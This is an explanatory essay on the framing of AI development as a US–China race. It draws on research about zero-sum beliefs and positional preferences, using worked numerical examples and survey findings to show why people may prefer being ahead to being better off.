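# Zero-sum beliefs, positional preferences and the framing of AI as a race

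## What it means to frame AI as a race

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, above all between the United States and China. To frame AI as a race is to judge its development by which country leads. One can also judge it by how well it turns out for the people it affects, whichever country leads. Psychologists, economists and scholars of international relations have long studied why people care about being ahead of others, mostly without AI in mind.

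People may agree that their country must win the AI race for different reasons. Some think that whatever a rival gains, they lose, some want to be on top for its own sake, and others fear what a stronger rival would do to them. The question is whether the first two motives make "we must stay ahead" more persuasive than "this must go well for everyone", and how much they explain beyond security fears and commercial interests. It concerns both leaders and the public, chiefly in the United States and China because most of the evidence comes from there.

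### Frames and framing effects

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some of its features over others. A framing effect is the difference this makes to people's opinions. In the narrowest case, two wordings carry the same information. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die. In politics, speakers more often emphasize different facts about the same subject. Political scientists call this emphasis framing, and it is the kind that matters for AI.

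Whether people see AI as a race affects what they conclude from the same evidence. The law professor Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine per cent to two within thirteen months. Someone who sees a race concludes that the lead is disappearing and it is time to hurry. Abiri argues instead that a lead lasting only months is not worth giving up safety rules for. Someone who mainly wants AI to go well for everybody might notice that two countries now have systems this powerful and both need to be careful with them.

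A common model of framing treats an opinion as a weighted sum. Each consideration has a value, which is how strongly it counts for or against something, and a weight, which is how much it is on the person's mind when she answers. Suppose a voter is thinking about a law that would make AI companies test their systems before release. She expects it to make AI safer, which she scores at +4, and to help China catch up, which she scores at −5. If safety has 60 per cent of her attention, her opinion comes to 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = +0.4, so she is mildly in favour. Then she hears a speech about Chinese progress, and the weights swap. Her opinion is now 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.4, so she opposes the law, although she expects the same results from it as before.

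If she had scored China's catching up at zero in the model, the same speech would have left her in favour, at +1.6. Talk of a race should therefore move people only to the extent that they already care about rank, or about what comes with it. This is why the psychology of being ahead matters for AI policy.

Real speeches usually combine emphasis with factual claims. To isolate the effect of a text, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give different texts to randomly chosen groups of respondents and attribute the difference in answers to the texts. If one text contains an extra claim about what China is doing, researchers cannot tell whether the emphasis or the added information changed the answers.

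Sometimes only the label changes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The new term is "super intelligence". According to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), Trump told reporters he made the change "because it's not artificial". The order did not change the systems themselves, and only an experiment could show whether the new name changes anyone's opinion of them.

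### The race frame and the shared-outcome frame

The race frame, or relative-advantage frame, presents success in AI as being ahead of others. The clearest official example is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the main title *Winning the Race*. Its introduction opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this race to the space race, which America won. A government web page, *AI Action Plan*, has nearly the same passage but refers to "security" benefits instead of military ones.

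The comparison with rivals also appears in the practical measures. The White House wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep updating their joint assessments of how the United States' adoption of AI tools compares with that of its competitors and adversaries. It also wants American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

The plan does include good outcomes, such as new medicines and materials, a higher standard of living and "a new golden age of human flourishing", and it has a short passage on misuse, theft and unforeseen risks. But it presents the golden age as a reward for winning the race, and as one for the American people. Readers would have to judge whether the policy had worked by where the United States ranked against other countries.

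Trump made the same case more bluntly in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. When a reporter raised this the next day, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He repeated the slogan in capitals on social media, where he also argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

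At the United Nations on 22 September, President Trump called American technology "second to none" (Roll Call, *Factbase Transcripts*) and declared that the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A week later, at the White House, he said that AI would have only winners and losers, with no second place. The source for that remark is a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026), which also mentions that Washington and Beijing had just agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. So a president can freely describe AI as a race and still deal with the rival.

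The shared-outcome frame, or absolute-outcome frame, defines success in AI as a good result for those it affects, whoever is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's slogan and warn in reply of "a race that all humanity could lose". They see three dangers in racing. The rival might win. The race might cause a war, because it would encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions and leave them unsure of the balance of power. Or people might lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built them. They advise the United States to put safety first, both on its own and jointly with others.

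The argument is also made in China, where Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University objects that talk of a race makes speed the priority, turns information sharing into a political problem and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposes treating AI as "a shared challenge". The United States and China would still compete, but they would manage risks separately, starting small with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to discuss incidents. The last of these is close to what the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

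Many people use both frames. The first item on Rendall and colleagues' list, the possibility of China winning, is a race argument. Choosing a frame also doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of the facts. A voter can believe that AI might go badly for the whole world and still want the United States to be ahead if it does.

### Zero-sum and positive-sum situations

Critics of the race frame often call it zero-sum. Abiri, who finds the same rhetoric among AI companies as among officials, writes that it recasts AI development as a zero-sum contest, and Xiao uses the same word. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. A situation is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so that gains and losses always add up to nothing. In a positive-sum situation they can add up to more than nothing. Here are four invented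 cases for two countries, with gains and losses counted from where each country started:

| What happens | Gain to A | Gain to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys chips from a fixed supply that B would otherwise have had | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| A and B warn each other about flaws in their AI systems | +4 | +6 | +10 |
| A brings out a better product and B's firms lose some sales | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| An AI accident spreads through both countries | −20 | −20 | −40 |

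Competition for the chips is zero-sum only while the supply is fixed. Once the manufacturer opens another factory, A can have more without B having less. The better product raises the total but leaves B's firms worse off, so a positive sum does not mean that everyone gains. Nobody wins from the accident, and Rendall and colleagues have a far larger version of it in mind.

The order of finish in a race is always zero-sum, since one runner can move up only if another moves down, but the rewards may not be. Trump's remark about no second place therefore amounts to a factual claim that the rewards of AI depend entirely on the ranking. This may be close to the truth for some military uses, since one side's strength makes the other more vulnerable. It is a poor description of a new medicine, which can cure patients in both countries no matter whose laboratory found it.

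### One agreement and three reasons to refuse it

Now suppose countries A and B can sign an agreement about AI. The figures cover everything citizens value in the result, such as income, health and safety, but exclude anything either country might later do to the other using its new position.

| | A gets | B gets | Total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 3 | 8 | +2 |
| Agreement | 10 | 15 | 25 | −5 |

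A citizen of A who looks only at her own country's result accepts, since 10 is more than 5. The agreement is positive-sum, and both countries gain from it. It also moves A from slightly ahead to clearly behind. She might refuse for any of three reasons. (There are others, such as doubt that B would keep its word. The example assumes that it would.)

She may hold a zero-sum belief, meaning she believes the situation is zero-sum whether or not it is. If so, she does not accept the figures in the table. She thinks the total is fixed at 8, so if B gets 15, A must end up at −7. Refusing is sensible given that belief, but she is wrong about the facts.

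She may have a positional preference. That means she values having more than others for its own sake, enough to accept having less in absolute terms. She believes every figure in the table and dislikes the last column. How strong must the dislike be? Let *g* be the share of the value of an extra unit that comes from having more of it than the other country; economists call this share the degree of positionality. If A gets *a* and B gets *b*, the result is worth this much to her:

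(1 − *g*) × *a* + *g* × (*a* − *b*) = *a* − *g* × *b*

The agreement is then worth 10 − 15*g* to her, and no agreement is worth 5 − 3*g*. She refuses when *g* is above 5/12, or about 0.42. She can therefore refuse even if she also values the gain itself, as long as being ahead makes up slightly more than two-fifths of what she values in it.

Or she may have an instrumental concern for position: she wants A to be ahead because B could use a lead to do harm later. She believes the table and would not mind coming second to a harmless neighbour. But the table leaves out what happens afterwards. If she puts the chance that B turns its lead against A at *q*, and the damage at *L*, she expects 10 − *q* × *L* from the agreement, and refuses when *q* × *L* is more than 5. With damage of 20, she needs to think the chance is above one in four. With damage of 100, anything over one in twenty will do,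 which is why people who imagine AI as a decisive weapon can turn down a very good bargain on a fairly small suspicion. (For simplicity this supposes that B is no danger while A leads.)

All three give the same answer to the agreement, but each needs a different reply. Information can correct the zero-sum belief. If seeing where the extra 17 units come from convinces her, she will no longer object.

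Better figures cannot correct the positional preference, because she has made no factual mistake. They may even strengthen her opposition by drawing attention to B's lead of 5, though she might change her mind for other reasons about what is worth wanting. Different terms could also persuade her to accept a deal. If B handed over 4 of its units, A would have 14 and B 11. A would then lead by more than it did before, and B would still have nearly four times what it gets without a deal. However, B's citizens might have positional preferences too.

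If someone refuses the agreement because she fears B's lead, only information about B's power or intentions can change that fear. A study of how many jobs the agreement would bring to A won't reduce it, but an inspection scheme, a limit on what B may build, or a record of how B's government has used its past advantages might. Such evidence can also confirm the fear, in which case she was right to refuse.

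The slogans of September 2026 suit all of these people. "Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't specify what the winner gets or what happens to everyone else, so each of them can fill it in. Other language is more specific. The argument that China would be the main winner from a slowdown invites zero-sum thinking, and "second to none" appeals to pride. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance appealed to fear when he warned, in a passage that Abiri quotes, that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. These statements don't show which appeal listeners respond to, and neither does a survey question that asks only about leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of its American respondents rated U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, but any of the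 three motives could explain such a rating.

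## The belief that one side's gain is another's loss

An American who tells a pollster that her country must lead in AI may think that every Chinese advance is a loss for America. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) calls such a zero-sum belief subjective, because people can hold it regardless of how resources are actually distributed. Her belief is about how the two countries' results are connected, and it doesn't show what she wants.

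### Competitiveness, distrust and dislike

Wanting to win is different from holding a zero-sum belief, which is the belief that one person can win only if someone else loses. The psychologist Patricia Andrews Fearon explains the difference in UBC Psychology's *New research*, an interview about her work with Friedrich Götz. When a firm has several jobs to fill, two strong candidates can compete and both succeed. She and Götz found that people who see life as zero-sum are more willing than others to use cut-throat tactics, but also more inclined to avoid competitions, which competitive people don't usually do. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* reports a similar finding. A voter can therefore believe that the AI race is zero-sum and still wish that no one were taking part.

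A zero-sum belief doesn't imply distrust, which is an expectation about how the other side will behave, or dislike, which is a feeling about that side. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* gives the example of a home-baked cake. A child knows that a bigger piece for his sister leaves less for him, and he can know this while adoring her. Conversely, two business partners may loathe each other and still agree that the firm is making them both rich.

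In practice these attitudes often go together. Davidai and Tepper point out that researchers can't yet tell whether the belief causes distrust, distrust causes the belief, or scarcity causes both. In *The zero-sum mindset* (2024), Andrews Fearon and Götz report experiments in which people saw others as more hostile when only one side could succeed. People who generally see the world as zero-sum saw others this way even when nobody had to lose.

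A belief about one subject also differs from a general outlook. Götz gives the example of someone who thinks that countries get rich only at each other's expense, but who is delighted when his spouse wins a promotion because it is good for them both. He holds a zero-sum belief about foreign policy but does not have a zero-sum mindset, the conviction that success in life generally works this way. Davidai and Tepper suspect that the general outlook shapes particular beliefs and is also built up from them. Almost all the research below measures either the general outlook or beliefs about money and social groups, so applying it to AI requires an extra inference.

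### From village life to questionnaires

The anthropologist George Foster developed this idea in rural Mexico. In *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), he proposed that many societies see the good things in life as fixed in quantity, so that work and exchange only move them from one person to another. The economists Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, add that this can be a fair description of a small farming society, where land and livestock are limited and technology hardly changes. The belief becomes a problem when it persists in a growing economy.

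In 2015 the psychologists Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke developed a questionnaire of eight statements to measure this belief, the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, and tested it in 37 countries. They described the belief as a general one about "the antagonistic nature of social relations", based on the assumption that the world contains a finite amount of goods. People who scored high trusted others less, had lower self-esteem and thought they were worse off than others.

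*A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* (Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues, 2018) pooled answers from 11,368 students in 43 countries. The average score was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 7. Chinese students averaged 4.07 and American students 3.30, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how far individuals spread around the average). Taiwan had the highest score and the Czech Republic the lowest. Scores tended to be higher in poorer countries and in countries where people define themselves more by their group. The students were volunteers from social science and business courses, so their answers are a poor guide to what Chinese or American adults think, and an even poorer guide to what their governments think. But the result goes against a guess that Andrews Fearon says she often hears, that competitive, capitalist Americans must score extremely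 high.

Andrews Fearon and Götz object that earlier scales ask mainly about money. When they gave 278 Italians both economic and general statements, the answers fell into two distinct groups. Their own scale avoids naming any particular area of life. (It compares life to a tennis match, which became a football match in French and Flemish and a cricket match in Urdu.) The World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers repeat across dozens of countries, has only one question on the subject, about wealth. The wordings differ a good deal:

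| Source | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Różycka-Tran and colleagues | "Life is so devised that when somebody gains, others have to lose" |
| World Values Survey | "People can only get rich at the expense of others" |
| Andrews Fearon and Götz | "The success of one person is usually the failure of another person" |
| Chinoy and colleagues (short form) | "In trade, if one country makes more money, then another country makes less money" |
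| Davidai and Tepper | "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy" |

Andrews Fearon and Götz used their own scale of zero-sum belief to study more than 10,000 people in Belgium, India, Italy, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A person's score stayed fairly stable over time. High scorers cooperated less, even when lives were at stake. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they were more likely to break distancing rules and refuse vaccination. Götz also told UBC Psychology that high scorers' incomes grew more slowly, regardless of starting income.

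Two papers suggest why zero-sum thinking persists despite the harm it does. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) distinguishes the belief from a decision rule, the habit of acting as one would in a zero-sum game. That habit benefits the agent in some positive-sum situations, so there is no general reason to expect it to die out. In the mathematical model in Gavrilets and Seabright's *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (2025), accurate beliefs replace inaccurate ones as long as people meet at random. If people mostly meet others who think alike, or copy those around them, mistaken beliefs can survive, and leaders can benefit from keeping like-minded followers together.

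### Family history and party

Chinoy and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on who holds the belief. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents online in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that gains for one side generally come at the other's expense. They did this for ethnic groups, for non-citizens and citizens, for trading countries, and for income classes.

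The answers were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.57, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. People who thought the rich gain at others' expense, a complaint typical of the left, were also more likely to think immigrants do, a complaint more typical of the right. Party loyalty does not easily explain this pattern, which suggests a shared outlook.

The economists measured that outlook with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the four answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. All four weights were positive and similar in size, so the measure is close to a plain average, which gives nearly identical findings. It accounts for a little over half of the variation in the answers. The rest is specific to the subject of each question, which is a reason not to assume that a high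 scorer will also see AI as zero-sum. Of the four questions, the one on trade between countries is closest to the AI race, and people were especially likely to answer it with "neither agree nor disagree".

The survey also asked about parents and grandparents. People whose families had risen economically were less zero-sum. A person's score was about 0.02 lower for each step they stood above their parents on a five-step scale of relative income. Immigrants averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants were also slightly less zero-sum, even if their own families had not immigrated.

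A family history of slavery, by contrast, is associated with stronger zero-sum beliefs, as one might expect given that slaveholders gained at the expense of the people they enslaved. Black respondents had the highest average zero-sum score of any racial group. Among them, those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored about 0.02 higher still, although 44 per cent did not know whether they had one. All these differences are small compared with the standard deviation across individuals, which is about 0.21, so family history leaves most of the variation unexplained.

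Younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, but they also grew up in a slower economy. To separate age from experience, Chinoy and colleagues used World Values Survey data from 72 countries. Within a country, people who had lived through faster growth in their first twenty years were less zero-sum. Growth explains differences between countries less well. The Chinese students in Różycka-Tran and colleagues' sample had grown up during one of the fastest economic expansions in history, yet they scored above the international average. Age itself may also matter. *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* reports four experiments with 2,473 people, in which older people held fewer zero-sum beliefs, partly because they thought more positively and saw resources as less scarce.

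Democrats are a little more zero-sum than Republicans on average, but the two parties overlap almost entirely. Democrats gave more zero-sum answers about ethnic groups, trade and income, while Republicans did so about non-citizens. In both parties, people with more zero-sum views were more likely to want redistribution, measures against racial and sex discrimination, and tighter immigration rules. When the economists removed the question closest to each policy, to avoid measuring the same opinion twice, these links shrank by about half but remained.

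Some of the results cross party lines. The most zero-sum quarter of Democrats voted for Donald Trump in 2016 at an unusually high rate, and Chinoy and colleagues suggest that Trump's way of setting groups against each other, including the United States and China, may have appealed to these voters. People with stronger zero-sum beliefs were also more likely to support spending on national defence. This is perhaps the finding most relevant to the AI race, but the economists mention it only in a note and leave it for others to explain.

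In *The politics of zero-sum thinking*, Davidai and Ongis (2019) propose a reason why conservatives and liberals see different subjects as zero-sum. They ran six studies with 3,223 people and concluded that conservatives think in zero-sum terms when someone challenges the status quo, and liberals when someone upholds it. In one study, more conservative participants were less likely to see wealth as zero-sum (a correlation of −0.27) but much more likely to see progress for women and minorities that way (0.61).

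To compare liberals and conservatives on the same subject, Davidai and Ongis also asked some participants whether they agreed that easier college admission for black students makes it harder for white students, and others whether they agreed that easier admission for white students makes it harder for black students. The same reasoning applies to both statements, because a college has a limited number of places. Conservatives agreed more with the first statement and liberals with the second.

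This would predict that American conservatives see Chinese gains in AI as more zero-sum than liberals do, because American leadership is the status quo and China's rise challenges it. The trade question in Chinoy and colleagues' survey suggests the reverse, since Democrats gave the more zero-sum answers. Nobody seems to have tested which holds for AI. General zero-sum scores also call for caution because the kind of zero-sum belief can matter. In *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*, Khan, Hei and colleagues found that voters' preferences in the 2024 presidential election were explained by whether they thought social groups gain at each other's expense, and not by whether they thought so about the economy.

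### Why people see losers where there are none

People mistakenly see even ordinary purchases as zero-sum. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021), in *Win–win denial*, described simple exchanges of goods and services and asked participants whether each party was better or worse off afterward. Economists would normally say that both were better off, since otherwise one of them would have refused. Participants often disagreed, and they thought buyers were less likely to benefit than sellers.

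Johnson and colleagues trace this belief mainly to two errors. People confuse wealth with money, and they forget that buyers have reasons for buying. A woman who pays £30 for a coat has £30 less in cash, but she now has a coat. If she wanted the coat more than the £30, she is better off, and so is the shopkeeper, who wanted the money more than the coat.

Davidai and Tepper identify three broad causes of zero-sum belief: this lack of reflection, real or imagined scarcity, and threat. Their discussion of threat comes close to the subject of AI. Americans often believe that China gains at their country's expense, but they are less likely to believe it gains at the expense of countries in which they have no stake. In an experiment, affirming that the United States had the advantage over China made Americans less inclined to see relations between the two countries as zero-sum.

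The zero-sum belief seems to come partly from worry about China. If it were simply a theory about how countries get rich, people would apply it to China's dealings with every country, and news about who is ahead would not change it. Speeches about a shrinking lead in AI may therefore create some of the zero-sum belief that makes them persuasive, though this experiment was not about AI.

### What happens when the belief changes

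Most of these findings are correlations, and the best test of causation so far gave rather different results. Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, ran a survey experiment in August 2024 with 2,116 adults in the United Kingdom. They asked a randomly chosen half to recall a time in their education or career when someone could succeed only if someone else lost out. The others recalled a time when several people could succeed without harming each other. Participants then played three roles, as a neighbourhood leader, the head of a technology company and an official in a country with a trade advantage, and chose among actions worded to match the kind of situation they had recalled. Neither version mentioned poverty or aid.

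The zero-sum version raised scores on a zero-sum scale by a modest 0.25 standard deviations. Participants could then give some of a £1 bonus to a charity fighting poverty abroad. Among the 1,050 people who received no other information, 83 per cent gave something after the positive-sum version and 76 per cent after the zero-sum one. The gap was 6.9 percentage points after adjusting for age, politics and other differences. The average gift hardly changed (54p against 51p). Balietti and Marino-Fages also told the other participants where their household stood in the world income distribution, and among them the effect on giving disappeared.

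Stated support for redistribution between countries, for an international body to carry it out, for globalisation and for migration was slightly lower after the zero-sum version, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the same data, however, people with stronger zero-sum views were more in favour of global redistribution, much as Chinoy and colleagues found for redistribution within the United States. Left-wing convictions or a hard life could lead people both to see the world as zero-sum and to want redistribution. If so, we could learn little from this correlation about how a zero-sum speech affects its audience.

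Both groups in the experiment received a prompt, so the gap in donations could come from the zero-sum version discouraging people, the positive-sum version encouraging them, or both. Giving pennies to poor people far away is also very different from competing with a powerful state. Still, the prompts changed people's zero-sum beliefs without clearly changing their policy opinions, which is a reason not to assume that zero-sum rhetoric sways opinion on AI policy. Balietti and Marino-Fages point out that politicians usually attach such claims to a specific policy, which might work better than the experiment's general prompt.

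### Which parts of AI are zero-sum

Whether a zero-sum belief about AI is a mistake depends on which good a person has in mind. First place is zero-sum within any one ranking, but the United States and China could each be first in a different ranking. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects to the image of a single finish line and a single victor because the two countries are following different paths to leadership.

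Market share is zero-sum too, since the shares always add up to 100 per cent, but sales are not, because the whole market can grow. Suppose American firms have 60 per cent of a world market worth $100 billion, and a few years later 50 per cent of one worth $300 billion. Their share has fallen by a sixth while their sales have risen from $60 billion to $150 billion, so a newspaper could truthfully report the change as a loss or a gain.

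Only one country can have military superiority over the other, but both can become more or less secure at the same time. If both let machines make nuclear decisions, each may be in more danger than if neither did. An official who treats superiority and security as the same thing will see only the zero-sum contest and miss the danger the two countries share.

Medical advances and avoided accidents often benefit both China and the United States, although a Chinese company that sells a new drug may take business from an American competitor. If a Chinese laboratory prevents an accident whose effects would have spread abroad, Americans benefit too. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, argues that AI advances in one country contribute to work in the other because supply chains, researchers, joint projects and open-source software cross borders.

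The belief that AI is zero-sum is therefore partly right, and people can disagree about it even when neither is wrong about any single good. Suppose two Americans agree that a Chinese gain of 10 in military superiority is a loss of 10 for the United States, and that a Chinese gain of 10 in medicine is a gain of 4. One thinks military power is 80 per cent of what is at stake in AI. For her, a general Chinese advance of 10 is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 4 = −7.2 to the United States, which is close to zero-sum. The other puts military power at 20 per cent, so for him the advance is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 4 = +1.2, and he welcomes it. They disagree about what AI will mostly be for, so telling her that medicine benefits everyone, which she already believes, would not change her mind.

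No study appears to have measured zero-sum beliefs about AI competition between countries, so it is unknown how many people hold them. Existing surveys cover related questions. For example, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers which country is ahead and how important it is that the United States leads, but not whether one country's gain is another's loss. People's impressions of what others believe are not a reliable substitute. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports twelve studies with 2,615 people, who consistently overestimated how zero-sum other people's beliefs were. If Americans and Chinese make the same error about each other, each side will expect a more determined rival than it faces.

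A useful survey would ask about each good separately, for example whether Americans lose when Chinese scientists use AI to find a cancer drug. It would also need to find out why people say yes. Someone may agree that a stronger Chinese AI industry means a weaker America only because she expects the Chinese government to use its new wealth against her country. Her concern for position is instrumental, but a single agree-or-disagree question would count it as a zero-sum belief.

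## Preferring to be ahead over being better off

A positional preference is a desire to be ahead of others, and someone can have it without holding the zero-sum belief that one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose an aunt leaves £20,000 to one niece and £30,000 to another, having decided on each gift separately. The first niece knows that both of them are richer and that her cousin's money did not come out of hers. She would still have preferred a will that gave her £18,000 and her cousin £10,000, because she would give up £2,000 to be ahead.

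### How much of the value lies in being ahead

The formula used earlier for the agreement between two countries also applies to her. If she has *a* and others have *b* on average, her situation is worth *a* − *g* × *b* to her. Here *g*, the degree of positionality, is the share of an extra unit's value that comes from being further ahead. She ignores what others have if *g* is 0, while if *g* is 1 she cares only about the gap and would accept poverty if it left others even poorer.

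Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, use a choice between two societies to show how researchers can measure *g*. The societies differ only in monthly incomes:

| | Her income | Average income | Her lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | $2,500 | $3,000 | −$500 |
| Society B | $2,040 | $2,000 | +$40 |

Society A is worth 2,500 − 3,000*g* to her and society B is worth 2,040 − 2,000*g*. These are equal when *g* is 0.46. Anyone who picks B gives up $460 a month to be just above the average instead of below it, and must have a degree of positionality higher than 0.46. (If people compare incomes by ratio and not by difference, the same choice implies 0.5.)

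A strong enough positional preference makes a positive-sum situation zero-sum for the people involved. The agreement that raises country A from 5 units to 10 and country B from 3 to 15 roughly triples their combined total. But if the citizens of both countries care only about the gap, it moves A from +2 to −5 and B from −2 to +5, and no other terms could satisfy one side more without satisfying the other less. At a degree of 0.4, both countries would sign, though A only just (4 against 3.8). People can therefore end up in a zero-sum contest because of their preferences, even if they hold no zero-sum beliefs.

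### The two-worlds question

Much of the evidence comes from a type of survey question that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway used at Harvard's School of Public Health in the 1990s. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. *Is More Always Better?* reported the results in 1998. Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town* gives the question about income. In one world you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the other you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both.

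Forty-eight per cent chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead, though popular accounts sometimes wrongly say that most people did. The result is less extreme than it sounds, because other people are eight times richer in the second world than in the first. By the formula above, anyone with a degree of positionality over 0.29 will choose the first, including some people who value money mainly for what it buys.

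The same people answered very differently about holidays, with 85 per cent choosing more weeks for themselves even if others had more still. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson notes in *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects findings from this literature, that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional subjects. Respondents were also more positional when they chose for their child than for themselves.

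A single choice shows only whether someone's degree of positionality is above or below one threshold. Alpizar and colleagues therefore gave 325 students at the University of Costa Rica seven choices between two societies. The students chose for an imagined grandchild, to help them forget their own circumstances. One society was the same in every choice, and in it the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average person 360,000. The alternatives had a lower average income, and the grandchild earned less in each one than in the last. A student who would give up 15,000 colones for a higher relative income, but not 30,000, had a degree of positionality between 0.125 and 0.25.

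The mean was 0.40, or 0.45 by the ratio method, but few of the students were close to it. Forty-four per cent were below 0.1, and 31 per cent were at the very top of the scale. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students followed a simple rule to save effort, or liked to think of themselves as people who do or don't care about status. But if the split is real, an appeal to national rank might move a large minority and have little effect on an even larger one, a difference the average response would not show.

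*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey that offered similar choices to 1,552 adults across Germany and let them answer that they had no preference. On income, a third (32.8 per cent) chose the positional world, in which they would earn €3,000 a month while others earn €2,000, over one in which they would earn €4,000 while others earn €6,000. Their children's intelligence was the only item on which more people chose the positional world than the other one. Debt had the smallest share choosing the positional world, at 16.4 per cent.

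*Positional goods in the United States and China* (Solnick, Hong and Hemenway, 2007) compared the two countries using survey choices. *Conspicuous consumption in the United States and China* (Jinkins, 2016) fitted a model of spending to data from both countries and estimated that a Chinese consumer cares 20 per cent more than an American one about what peers believe about her well-being. That difference is modest, and it concerns how people want to look to those around them. People who buy things to impress their colleagues may not care what American AI laboratories do.

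### Why safety is different

Position matters far more for some things than for others. In *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, Solnick and Hemenway (2005) extended their questions to many more areas of life, and *Mea Culpa* quotes the main results. People cared more about their relative position for goods, such as restaurant meals, than for bads, such as unpleasant dental treatment or potholes in their neighbourhood. They also cared more about it for public goods, such as local playgrounds, than for private ones. Health and safety were among the least positional subjects.

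*Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (Martinsson, Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson, 2003) reports a survey of a representative sample in Sweden. It concludes that cars are highly positional, meaning that people care a good deal about having a better car than others do, but that car safety may not be positional at all.

Macko (2025), in *Greed and Social Preferences*, asked 137 people to choose between having more than others, having the largest absolute amount, and having the same as everyone else. For health and sleep, they leaned towards the largest absolute amount. For income, 51 chose to have more than others, 32 chose the largest amount and 54 chose equality. The sample is small, but the health result agrees with the earlier work.

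Hemenway suggested to Harvard Magazine that people care more about position when something is useful for getting other things, like money, than when they enjoy it for itself, like a holiday. Visibility probably matters too, since neighbours see a car but not an insurance policy. The students studied by Alpizar and colleagues were indeed more positional about cars and housing than about insurance and holidays. Neither reason applies much to safety. Other people can't see that your car's brakes work, and the brakes stop your car just as well if everyone else's work too.

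### Positional goods and spending races

When people compete for position, each person's success harms the others. The economist Robert Frank calls this a positional externality in *Are Positional Externalities Different from Other Externalities?* (2004). A new purchase changes the standard by which people judge what they already have. If some candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits to job interviews, everyone else's suits look worse.

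This leads to waste, argues Frank, in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, because people care more about rank for some goods than for others. Imagine a woman who is thinking of adding a room to her house. The room is worth 10 to her, but 6 of that comes from having more space than her neighbour. To pay for it she must work overtime and lose free time worth 7, which she doesn't compare with anyone else's. Her neighbour is in exactly the same position. The table shows how the woman fares:

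| | Neighbour doesn't build | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't build | 0 | −6 |
| She builds | +3 | −3 |

Whatever the neighbour does, she is 3 better off if she builds. The neighbour reasons the same way, so both build, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had built.

Now suppose free time is as positional as space, so that six-tenths of its value also depends on comparison. When both work late, each gets back 4.2 of the lost 7, because the other is just as short of free time. Both come out 1.2 ahead, so the building is worth it. The loss in the first case arose because space was more positional than free time.

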